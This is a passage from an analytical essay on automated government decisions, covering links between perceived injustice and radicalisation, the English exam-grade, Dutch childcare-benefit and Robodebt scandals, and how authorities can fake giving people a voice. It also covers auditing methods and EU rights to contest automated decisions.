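Perceived injustice correlated much more strongly with intentions (0.28) than with attitudes (0.08). This gap may reflect the mix of samples, so it doesn't necessarily mean that a sense of injustice turns sympathisers into participants. Ten of the 13 samples for intentions concerned Islamist radicalism or consisted of Muslims, and their average correlation was 0.35. In the two samples that did not focus on a particular ideology, the average was 0.07, which could have been due to chance.

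Wolfowicz and colleagues conclude that the strongest predictors are generally factors that also predict ordinary crime, along with psychological ones. They doubt that changing attitudes could reduce the risk much. However, authorities can't always change a strong predictor. A government can't undo a prison sentence someone has served, but it can rewrite a refusal letter or reconsider a claim. A weak cause may still be worth addressing if it applies to millions of decisions.

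Whether legitimacy is a cause remains uncertain. Of the 206 samples in the review, 186 were surveyed only once. Someone who joins a violent group may lose respect for the authorities because of what the group teaches, or because the police have started to watch its members. The correlation between police contact and radical attitudes was 0.30, and here too either could cause the other.

### From sympathy to violence

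Wolfowicz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs ever act on them violently. This limits how much violence a change in attitudes can prevent. Suppose 50,000 people in a region sympathise with political violence and 0.5% of them, or 250, will commit it. If a better appeals system led one in ten sympathisers to change their minds, and those people would otherwise have been as likely as the rest to commit violence, there would be 25 fewer offenders.

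The true number would probably be lower, because the people won over by a fair hearing are unlikely to be those with a criminal record, radical friends and an attraction to risk. But sympathisers can help violent groups without taking part, for example by giving them money, and some attacks might be prevented if the groups lost that help. Saab and colleagues give this as one reason to study support for violence even though few supporters take part in it.

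Riots and mass disobedience may differ from terrorism because they need a crowd, whereas one person can plant a bomb. People are presumably more willing to join if they expect others to come too, so a small change in the number of angry people could make a large difference on some days and none on others. Surveys of individuals can't predict which days, and they also leave out how the authorities respond, such as the repression that drove many petitioners out of Beijing.

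Applying these findings to decisions made with AI requires another inference. Tausch, Saab and Pósch studied people's reactions to governments, foreign policy and police officers. Wolfowicz and colleagues pooled factors including time spent online, attendance at worship and mistreatment by teachers, but not whether people could appeal against an official decision, automated or otherwise. An algorithm might provoke less contempt than an official because it can't show people disdain, or more if people feel they have no control over it and can't find anyone who will take responsibility for it.

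An agency could directly test whether better appeals reduce disruptive protest and violence, but it would need a very large sample. It could randomly assign some of the people it turns down to either the existing procedure or an appeal with a real chance of success, then follow both groups. Suppose that 1% of people under the existing procedure would later take part in disruptive protest, and that the better appeal would cut this to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the agency would need about 35,000 people in each group. It would need far more to detect an effect on violence, which is much rarer. A study of a few thousand people could measure whether participants felt heard, became contemptuous or lost faith in lawful protest, but it would have little chance of detecting an effect on violence.

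## Algorithmic decisions that led to public protest or political crisis

To see when private anger leads to protest or political crisis, we need cases in which an automated system wronged many people, because surveys and experiments on individuals can't show this. Official bodies have investigated three such cases in detail: exam grades in England, childcare benefits in the Netherlands and the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt. All three relied on fairly simple formulas or scores. In England, students protested in the streets within days and the government reversed its decision. In the Netherlands and Australia, the authorities continued for years to demand money that people didn't owe.

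### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus. Students would instead get the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator. The grades mattered most to A-level students, whose results usually determine which university they get into.

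Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the grading models combined this information with the past results of the students or of earlier year groups. In a simplified example, if a school's record suggested two A grades in a class of 20, only the two top-ranked students got them, even if the teacher had estimated five. The third-ranked student would lose her estimated A partly because of earlier students' results.

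The A-level grading formula was meant to stop teachers from awarding "implausibly high" marks, but it seemed to penalise bright students from disadvantaged schools, as The Independent's *A-level exam chaos* reports. Ofqual had consulted the public beforehand, with 12,623 respondents (Ofqual, 2020), but students could not use the consultation to contest their own grades because they had not yet received them.

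On 13 August, students learned that the process had set more than a quarter of a million A-level results below their teachers' estimates, according to Times Higher Education's *Uncertainty mounts as A-level appeals guidance withdrawn*. Tens of thousands of applicants had missed the grades their universities required.

Less than 48 hours before the results, education secretary Gavin Williamson had promised that students could fall back on their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for appeals based on these marks on 15 August and withdrew them within hours, according to Research Professional News' *Ofqual removed appeals guidance for A level results hours after publishing it*. Students protested outside Downing Street, and some parents started legal action, according to PoliticsHome's *A-level chaos after exam regulator withdraws appeal guidance*.

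On 17 August 2020, four days after the results, Ofqual's chair announced that students would get the grades their teachers had submitted (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*). In the end, they received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, 2020, *Summer 2020 results analysis*). Nobody's grade went down, so the reversal didn't anger a new group of students.

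### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years the tax authority took an "all or nothing" approach, under which parents who couldn't account for a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole allowance.

*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry into benefit fraud policy, concludes that the law made recipients responsible for the accuracy of complicated information and then treated their small mistakes as fraud. Agencies also used data to decide whom to check, which made some groups more likely to come under suspicion, and they shared risk scores that the committee calls unsubstantiated. These scores could affect who was investigated, but the repayment rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, and more accurate scores would not have changed that rule.

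Parents could object and go to court, but the committee found that the administrative courts failed to protect people despite knowing how devastating the policy was. In a speech on receiving the report, the speaker said that fighting the system had been more or less hopeless from the start (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing approach only in October 2019. By then journalists and a few members of parliament had been pursuing the story for some time. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

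(The press did not only help the victims. The later inquiry found that journalists, along with members of parliament, had earlier driven the demand for a tougher fraud policy.)

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award was about €40,400. The government has paid more than €1.7 billion in total, according to its answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate.

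Victims with larger losses can claim more in one of two ways. They can tell their story to a foundation called SGH, which uses it to work out an amount, or they can list their losses at the finance ministry's digital desk. Both routes follow the same principles. The desk can make an offer after a month, while SGH takes three times as long and has a waiting list in some regions. Yet four in five victims choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

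That is striking evidence that people want to be heard, because these parents, unlike the participants in most experiments, give up something real for it. But they may also expect a good listener to award them more money, or not trust a website run by the ministry whose tax officials ruined them.

Their choice has slowed the processing of claims. SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's aim of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027.

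The courts are still finding new harm. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). Over eight years the authorities had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from their mother, who lost her home twice. She got nearly €200,000 back but had to spend all of it on her debts. The court called the case exceptional even by the standards of the scandal, and the ruling doesn't automatically apply to other children. On 3 December three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the government about the ruling (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

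### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was meant to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied heavily on "income averaging", as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits. The program then calculates a debt for failing to report A$13,000 that she never earned in that period.

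To disprove this, possibly years after leaving the job, she would need to show when she had earned the money. Some recipients couldn't respond to the letters at all because of disability, disadvantage or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Others received false debts but did not pay them, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the total number of victims at more than 500,000.

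Unlike the Dutch parents, Australians who appealed could win. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, but the scheme continued. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so later appellants couldn't cite earlier wins. As with property tax in Cook County, individual corrections did not change the general pattern.

The Robodebt scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based even partly on income averaging. The Conversation credits these outcomes to a combination of activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid.

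A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, then uncovered information that the original settlement had not taken into account. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement that gives about 125,000 registered claimants A$475 million in compensation, an average of A$3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The new payments are due before the end of 2026, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that they won't count as taxable income.

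### Possible reasons for the difference

| | England | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Teachers' estimates and rankings adjusted to past results | Full repayment after small mistakes, with risk scoring in fraud checks | Annual income averaged over fortnights |
| **Scale** | Over 250,000 lowered results | 43,753 recognised parents | 381,000 people who wrongly repaid money |
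| **Appeal at the time** | Mock-exam route withdrawn within hours | Courts that failed to protect parents | Tribunal that corrected individual cases only |
| **Time until the rule changed** | Four days | Many years, until 2019 | About four years |
| **Public reaction** | Street protests and legal threats | Press and parliamentary pressure, then a cabinet's resignation | Campaigns, press criticism and class actions |
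| **What changed the decisions** | Public pressure | Courts, journalists and members of parliament | Court cases, activism and journalism |
| **Redress in 2026** | Settled by the higher grades in 2020 | Unfinished | Payments due by the end of the year |

The obvious difference is timing. The lowered grades all arrived on one morning. If the 381,000 Australians had received their debts at an even rate over four years, about 260 people across the country would have received one each day. If the Dutch cases were spread evenly over ten years, there would have been 12 a day. Students could find others whose grades had been lowered by asking classmates in person or in a group chat, while a parent with a tax demand had no particular reason to think that anyone else had one.

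But timing can't be the whole explanation. Australia's scheme ran for almost three more years after 2016, even though the criticism was public by then and people with false debts could easily learn that they weren't alone.

Shame may have mattered as much. The royal commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". One victim of Dutch fraud policy told the inquiry about being ashamed, and said most people around them still didn't know what had happened. People who hide an accusation from their friends are unlikely to protest about it publicly. Nobody had accused the students of anything, and they already belonged to a group, with classmates, parents and teachers who could all see what had gone wrong.

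The burden of proof helps explain why the benefit debts lasted so long. A student already had a second opinion in her favour, the teacher's estimate on file, while someone accused of a debt from 2011 had to find the evidence herself. The burden of proof doesn't also explain the lack of mass protest, since having to prove your innocence with payslips you no longer have could make you angrier.

The lack of an appeal is the weakest explanation for the protests. If people protest because they have no working channel, the Dutch parents had every reason to protest after years of losing in court. The chaos over mock exams must have added to the students' anger, but it probably didn't start the protests. *A-level results* (Gregory and Barnes, 2020) reported the withdrawal half an hour after midnight and already showed students outside Downing Street. A working appeal might not have satisfied the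 students, because many of them objected to the formula itself, not to mistakes in applying it.

In England, the government also had less to lose by backing down, because higher grades cost the treasury little at first, whereas refunding false debts is expensive. The Dutch inquiry found that agencies had counted on recovering money from wrongly paid benefits, which gave them an incentive to look for fraud even where there was none. The English students also had a deadline because university places were filling up, and everyone knew that a correction a year later would be nearly worthless to them.

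With only three cases, we can't separate these explanations. England differed from the other two countries in timing, shame, deadlines and cost, so any one of these, or only the combination, could have made the difference. The students also protested during a pandemic, when normal life had stopped and the news was full of government failures. A more useful case would be a benefits agency that sent 100,000 false debt notices on the same morning. Protests would suggest that timing was decisive, while silence from the recipients would suggest that shame was.

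All three cases are also famous because somebody exposed them. The list would leave out an equally bad system that nobody exposed, or a bad system that an ordinary appeal fixed in its first month. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often algorithmic mistakes lead to protest, or how often a good appeals process prevents it.

These protests and resignations were not signs of instability, because a demonstration outside Downing Street is an accepted form of protest and a cabinet that resigns over a scandal is following the constitution. The victims were harmed far more than public order was. According to SBS News, some people affected by Robodebt went without food or died by suicide.

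### What silence can tell us

Years without protest do not necessarily mean that people accept an authority's system, as the Dutch figures show. By 8 April 2021, nearly three months after the scandal brought down the cabinet, 31,325 parents had applied for redress. The government eventually recognised 43,753 victims. Even if all the early applicants were genuine victims, at least 12,428 victims (28%) had still not come forward by that date. The true number is probably higher, because about 37% of all applicants turned out not to qualify.

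Some of these people may not have realised that the authority had wronged them, which is different from both keeping quiet about a grievance and accepting a fair decision.

Others applied and then gave up. The redress office made a quick initial check of each application, then a fuller review with more time, more information and more room for parents to tell their story. About 14,740 parents failed the initial check but turned out to be victims at the fuller review. Subtracting from the ministry's totals suggests that they were about 43% of those who failed the check and carried on. Another 5,286 people stopped after the initial refusal. If the same share of them were victims, that would be about 2,250 people.

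That is probably too high, because people with hopeless claims had more reason to stop. The ministry mentions objections from applicants who had no children or had never received the allowance. Still, the number is unlikely to be zero.

A lack of protest is good evidence that people are satisfied only if they would probably protest when wronged. Suppose a satisfied group has a 1% chance of protesting visibly in a given year, and a wronged group whose members are scattered and ashamed has a 10% chance. A year without visible protest is then 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely if the group is satisfied. Someone who began by thinking the group equally likely to be satisfied or wronged should now put the chance that it is satisfied at only about 52%.

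Now suppose that the wronged group is more like the students and has a 90% chance of protesting. A quiet year is then 0.99/0.10 = 9.9 times as likely if the group is satisfied as if it is wronged, and the chance of satisfaction rises to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two groups is real. If a whole year group received its grades and nobody complained, that would be decent evidence that the grades seemed fair, whereas the absence of marches by people waiting for home care is almost no evidence that they are satisfied.

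More quiet years don't help much, because whatever kept people silent in one year will usually keep them silent in the next.

### Recent complaints and their stated motives

Calling an incident a reaction to automated decisions requires evidence of the participants' motives, such as their own statements or a court finding. A commentator who links an attack to an unpopular algorithm is only guessing at the attacker's motive. Even the students may not have been objecting to the algorithm itself. *England exams regulator Ofqual suspends appeals policy* (Goodfellow, 2020) describes them as protesting against their results, and they might have been just as angry if officials had marked them down by hand.

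The same caution applies to the Dutch scandal's latest dispute. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that parents and children reacted angrily in September 2026 when they learned that the government would not, for the time being, keep its promise to reassess the files of all the children whom the authorities had removed from their homes. Automated risk scoring is part of the scandal's history, but these families were objecting to the broken promise.

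In Australia in November 2026, media reports called Tax Office letters about employers' unpaid pension contributions another Robodebt, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed that the government had paused them, according to *ATO claps back at 'Robodebt' allegations* (Tse, 2026). The Tax Office defended its work by pointing to the A$2.2 billion it had collected. The dispute involved complaints rather than street protests, and the press comparison doesn't establish that the letters were unlawful or even wrong. But Robodebt's critics in 2016 had no earlier scandal to point to, and the familiar name may now help people in separate cases recognise a shared problem much sooner.

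## Ways to make people feel heard without giving them influence

In the 1980s the psychologist Ronald Cohen warned that an authority could make itself look fair by inviting people's views and then ignoring them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley repeated the warning in their 1990 paper with good reason, since students in their experiment rated a procedure as fairer when they could comment on a goal that nobody was going to change. The experimenter had told those students the truth, but an authority willing to mislead people or withhold information has more ways to make them feel heard.

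### Letters that show understanding

One option is to send kinder letters. USC (2024) describes an experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, published as *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). People described a difficult situation in their lives and got a reply from either an AI or an untrained person. The researchers also varied who they said had written the reply, so some people read an AI's words believing that a human had written them. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard by about the same amount.

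Suppose AI wording raises people's rating of how heard they feel by one point, and an AI label lowers it by one. An agency that sends AI-written letters over a clerk's signature gains a point. If it admits that AI wrote them, people feel no more heard than they would by an untrained clerk, although the agency still saves the clerk's time. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) points out that this is roughly what happened in the experiment. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

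*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 people. An AI wrote all the replies, but people found them more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. Some participants correctly suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, and they thought less of it.

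Telling people that a human and an AI worked together doesn't seem to help. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as less empathic and less reliable when the label credited an AI, and crediting a human and an AI together did no better. An agency whose staff carefully check every AI draft might therefore gain nothing by saying so, which gives it a reason to mention only the staff.

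In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) used only accurate labels and let people choose who would reply to them. Participants in the first three studies imagined the situations, and those in the fourth wrote about their own lives.

| Participants | Who wrote the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
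|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Research assistants | 58% | 0.84 |
| 195 students | People selected for writing well | 62% | 0.21 |
| 148 adults | Strangers recruited online | 58% | 0.26 |

The AI's lead was in overall quality in the first study and in feeling heard in the others. People preferred to hear from a human but felt more heard by the AI when they chose it. In the third study, the AI had only a small lead over good human writers, but that study took its AI replies from earlier research, and half of its situations were happy. Most refusal letters are probably worse than any reply in these experiments, so an agency that replaced them with AI-written letters might see a larger improvement.

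The fourth study's comparison left out people who always chose a human, because they never received an AI reply. An agency would send its AI letters to those people too, and they might react less well than the people who were compared.

People also felt more heard when they thought the writer had made an effort, and they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. A long letter about the details of someone's case used to be decent evidence that a person had spent time on it. An AI can write one in seconds, but readers apparently still take it as a sign of effort.

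However, "feeling heard" in the studies by Wenger and colleagues meant feeling comforted, cared for and validated. Felt voice also requires believing that someone considered what you said. Participants wanted only sympathy from the writer, and in one scenario they imagined that their father had died in his sleep, so a letter could not change the outcome. Someone who asks for more hours of care and receives a well-written, sympathetic refusal might feel comforted, or might find the sympathy insulting.

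A sympathetic letter could also leave out what an appellant most needs. According to USC, one strength of the AI was that it did not overwhelm people with practical suggestions. But for an aged care applicant, a suggestion such as "send us a report from your doctor about the ventilator" may be the only sentence in the letter that gives her any influence. An agency that adjusted its letters to get the best ratings for feeling heard might delete that sentence.

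Two neighbours can tell they were sent a form letter by comparing their copies. That won't work with AI-written letters, which can differ in every sentence even if nobody considered either neighbour's case.

### A little control

People may also accept a procedure more readily if they can change a small part of it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict high school students' results on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus.

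In the second study, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't alter its predictions. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it. The share was also 71% when the limit was 5 percentiles, and 68% when it was 2.

Cutting the permitted adjustment by 80% therefore made almost no difference. Two percentiles is very little compared with an average error of 17.5, and people with that limit adjusted by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount. An authority could conclude from this that it should offer the smallest choice people will notice.

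But nobody deceived these participants, and those who could adjust the model earned more because they used it more. They were also choosing a tool for predicting other people's scores, whereas a student whose university place depended on her own predicted score might care a great deal about the difference between 2 percentiles and 10.

In aged care, one example might be letting applicants choose the day of the assessor's visit. The choice is real and offering it is considerate, but it doesn't affect the funding. It becomes a sham if the agency presents it as a say in the funding decision.

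Some controls do nothing. Kristen Vaccaro's study *The Illusion of Control* tested settings that supposedly adjusted a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. The earlier study had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two versions of the feed was about 0.13 points, and that was for a slider that worked. Merely seeing a slider made no clear difference. People who used one, real or fake, seemed slightly more satisfied, but only about 30% of those who had a slider used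 it.

This contrasts with Avery's finding that the opportunity to speak mattered more than speaking. Perhaps a right of appeal can signal respect even when unused, while a slider on a Twitter feed is too trivial to do so.

Fake controls can be expensive for a company that gets caught. Hsu and colleagues recount that Facebook's "Friends Only" setting still shared people's data with apps their friends used, and that the company later paid a $5 billion settlement. A suspicious user can also test a slider by moving it and watching what happens. An appeal process is harder to test because an appellant can't easily submit the same appeal twice with different evidence, and she has no reason to try if she blames herself for losing.

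### Explanations that explain little

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes research in which people could find moderately fair decisions more acceptable if they came with strong, intuitive explanations. People could also judge fair decisions negatively if they lacked transparency. An agency that cared only about its ratings might therefore decide to spend its money on explanations.

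A persuasive explanation can be false. If a claim is refused based on a formula, a language model can write a plausible reason for the refusal without any information about how the formula produced it. The claimant sees only that reason and has nothing to compare it with.

A useful explanation includes something people can dispute. Graham Crossan can't contradict "Your needs do not meet the threshold for this level," but if he were told "The assessor recorded that you can eat without help," he could reply that he does need help eating. People can expose an empty explanation by asking which fact, if it were different, would have changed the result. If the agency can't answer, it probably hasn't explained its decision.

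In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people applied for loans and could improve their qualifications and reapply. Whether the AI model was actually fair made no clear difference to how fair they thought it was or to their willingness to keep using it. The estimated effect on perceived fairness was 0.59 points, with a plausible range of −0.47 to 1.69. Even the top of that range is small compared with the spread in ratings of the fair model, which typically varied by about 5 points either side of the average.

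An applicant who sees mainly her own results can't easily tell whether a model treats other groups worse. She might have missed the unfairness even without a second chance, so this finding doesn't show that the chance to reapply distracted people from it. But it does suggest that an authority can't rely on applicants to notice an unfair system just because they deal with it repeatedly.

### Wearing people out and giving way to the loudest

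Long queues and complicated forms reduce the number of people who object while letting an authority say truthfully that anyone may, though they don't make anyone feel heard. If an appeal has five steps and one person in five gives up at each, only 0.8^5, or about 33%, of the people who start will finish, even though no single step looks outrageous. Patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups described something like this when they talked about waiting days for calls back.

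Outsiders usually can't tell whether an authority created the obstacles on purpose or is just understaffed, and the effect on the applicant is the same. Counting how many people drop out at each step would show where the obstacles are. If the authority knows that one form drives away people with good claims and keeps it anyway, understaffing becomes a less believable excuse.

Another method is to give in only to people who could cause trouble. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2014) tested this with online requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third of the counties responded to an ordinary request. Wu, who later replicated the main analyses, reports that counties were considerably more responsive when the request threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials. Claiming to be a loyal Communist Party member made no significant difference.

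People who make threats get actual influence here, but the channel may be a sham for everyone else. Others may hear that someone's complaint succeeded and conclude that the channel works, without learning that it succeeded because of the threat. If they do learn this, they learn that threats work better than appeals, much as people do when a government ignores appeals and then gives in after a riot.

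An authority might defend favouring loud complainants as a way of prioritising urgent problems. Comparing complaints of similar merit would test that defence, because urgency isn't the reason if loud complainants win and quiet ones lose.

### Online consultation in China

Governments that don't face competitive elections have also built channels for public comment. Owen's *Participatory Authoritarianism* describes how local authorities in Russia and China let citizens deal directly with officials on policy while limiting and directing how citizens take part. La Vie des idées (2026) explains that this appeals to the Chinese government because it can gather information and defuse possible unrest without giving up control.

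In *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits* (2017), the political scientist Rory Truex tested how websites that let people take part in lawmaking affected public opinion in China. The country's legislature, the National People's Congress, had set up the websites, and Truex randomly chose which survey respondents saw them. Only less educated people who were excluded from politics became more satisfied with the regime and felt that the government was more responsive after seeing them.

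Educated people may have been less impressed because they already knew about the websites or doubted that officials would act on comments. People with political connections may have had better ways to get what they wanted. The websites impressed those with the least influence elsewhere, which seems at odds with the experiments by Van Prooijen and colleagues, in which having a say made less difference to people who depended heavily on an authority.

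Chinese respondents may also be afraid to criticise the government in a survey. This is less of a problem because the people who didn't see the websites had the same reason to be careful, but it would matter if the websites reminded people that the government was paying attention to what they said.

Truex's respondents only saw the websites. *Participation Disenchants*, by Bogs, used survey data and online fieldwork to study people in China who had taken part in politics online. Their first experience seemed to reduce their belief that participating online could achieve anything, because they saw how little the government responded.

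Bogs calls this an "information-propaganda trade-off". The government learns more if more people comment, but the people who comment become harder to impress. A website that hardly anyone uses could be good propaganda but would tell the government little. The finding is less secure than Truex's because participation wasn't randomly assigned, though it is consistent with Li's evidence that petitioning tended to reduce trust.

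Seeing other people's requests doesn't necessarily help the government either. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a Chinese government initiative let social media users post public requests for medical help. In *Authoritarian responsiveness and political attitudes during COVID-19*, Wei, Yao and Zhang showed survey participants real posts, but this did not improve their ratings of the government. The posts may have drawn as much attention to the shortage of help as to the government's offer of it.

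Comments on draft laws are less visible because only the officials who receive them can see them (Wilson Center, 2024), so a commenter can't find out whether the government ignored thousands of others who made the same point. In Folger's experiments, what people heard from others could turn having a say in the decision from an advantage into a disadvantage. Keeping comments private may protect the authority from that reaction.

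Still, some of these practices do give people some influence. La Vie des idées also cites work by Truex, which found that consultation on legislation measurably affects policy, and research by Yoel Kornreich on how people with a shared interest in an issue use online platforms to steer officials' decisions within narrow limits. A government that wants information has some reason to act on it, since people who never see a result may stop providing any.

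### When the authority is honest about it

An authority can also let people speak and tell them plainly that what they say won't change the decision. A family whose local school is certain to close may want the council to know what the school meant to them, and listening to them is a decent thing to do. The council might also learn something that helps it handle the next closure better. This deceives nobody if the family knows before the meeting that the closure is final.

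Hsu and colleagues discuss a parallel in medicine. A sugar pill can help patients even when the doctor tells them what it is (an "open-label" placebo). The American Medical Association's guidelines forbid placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent, but not every patient would insist on this. In a 2013 survey, 76% of participants thought a placebo was acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, and about 21% thought placebos were never acceptable.

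That tolerance probably doesn't extend to a secret sham appeal. A doctor who gives a placebo is at least trying to make the patient feel better, whereas an agency that runs a sham appeal mainly benefits itself by avoiding complaints and the cost of valid claims.

Some philosophers and psychologists defend sympathetic AI on similar grounds. According to Wenger and colleagues, they think it matters whether the recipient feels comforted, not whether the AI has feelings. This is reasonable for a lonely person who wants comfort and knows that an AI is providing it. It's a poor defence of an appeals office, because people appeal to get a decision changed, and they can feel better without knowing whether anyone considered changing it.

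Even an honest authority may get some of the benefit of a false impression if people don't take in its warning, as the students in the 1990 experiment perhaps didn't. It can hardly be blamed for this if it gave the warning clearly once, but it would be if it put the warning where few people would read it.

A more serious objection is that an authority may make voice non-binding when it doesn't have to. A doctor who gives a patient honestly labelled sugar pills when a working drug is available has told the truth but still treated the patient badly. Similarly, an agency that could correct a wrongful refusal isn't excused by announcing in advance that it won't. Openly non-binding voice is easiest to defend when the decision really is final or when people also have a proper appeal. Even then, timing matters, because an aged care applicant who spends three weeks in a comforting conversation has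 only one week left to request a review.

### Cheaper to fake, and perhaps easier to catch

Pretending to consider an appeal used to take almost as much work as considering it. To write a specific, personal reply, a clerk had to read the appeal, and might then notice that the person was right. If an agency gets 10,000 appeals a year and a good reply takes 20 minutes, the replies take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time staff. An agency that didn't want to pay for those staff had to send form letters, which people could recognise.

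A language model can write 10,000 personal replies to appeals at very little cost, even if the program that makes the decisions never receives the appeals. A reply could mention an applicant's ventilator, her husband's injured back and her doctor's name even though the result had no chance of changing. In the earlier break-even calculation, this could increase what an authority gains from a sham appeals process while making the sham harder for any one person to detect.

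But AI also makes some checks easier. An auditor could use it to write 200 pairs of appeals, identical except for one fact that ought to decide the case, and submit them to a copy of the system. If both appeals in every pair got the same result, the fact would very probably change the result in less than 1.5% of such pairs (3 divided by 200), and the agency would struggle to argue that it considers that fact. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* used a related method, rewording complaints to see whether the remedy changed. Appellants could also pool their letters and have a language model look for the same reasoning in different words.

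Automated systems may also leave better records than people do. Nobody can prove that a clerk read a letter attentively, but a log can show whether the text of an appeal reached the program that decided it. These checks depend on access, and an agency running a deliberate sham is unlikely to lend an auditor a copy of its system or keep incriminating logs, so outsiders may need a court order or a whistleblower.

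General suspicion of AI could spread faster than proof that any particular agency uses it. If people think less of a supposedly human reply when they suspect that an AI helped, as Rubin and colleagues found, then an honest agency whose staff write every letter themselves may lose credibility along with the dishonest ones.

Tests of the system also can't show intent, which distinguishes sham voice from neglect. Officials are unlikely to admit to a sham if asked directly. *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation* used a list experiment to study whether 1,377 provincial and city leaders in China were willing to use citizens' preferences in making policy. In a list experiment, each person says how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, and some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average answer were 2.1 for the short list and 2.5 for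 the long one, the extra statement would be true of about 40% of respondents, although no individual would have admitted it. An appeals office could use this method to ask its reviewers whether they usually decide before reading the appeal.

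## Legal rights to contest automated decisions

Whether an appeals office may lawfully decide an appeal before reading it depends on where the person lives, what the decision concerns and how much of it a computer made. Some laws guarantee only that the person can object and that somebody must respond. Others also require a reviewer with the power to change the decision. Without that requirement, the person's influence depends largely on the goodwill of the organisation that turned them down.

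### Fully automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's main rule is Article 22 of its data protection regulation, the GDPR. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* sets out people's right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented.

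When an automated decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. Someone refused a loan by a bank's computer therefore has these rights in every EU country, but the rights of someone who loses a welfare benefit may depend on national law.

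Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't expressly require that the human who intervenes be able to change the decision. In 2018, the EU's data protection regulators tried to fill this gap with guidance that calls for a reviewer with the authority and ability to change the decision. *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest can't be reduced to human intervention or to a general objection. That seems right, since Article 22 mentions human intervention and contesting the decision separately.

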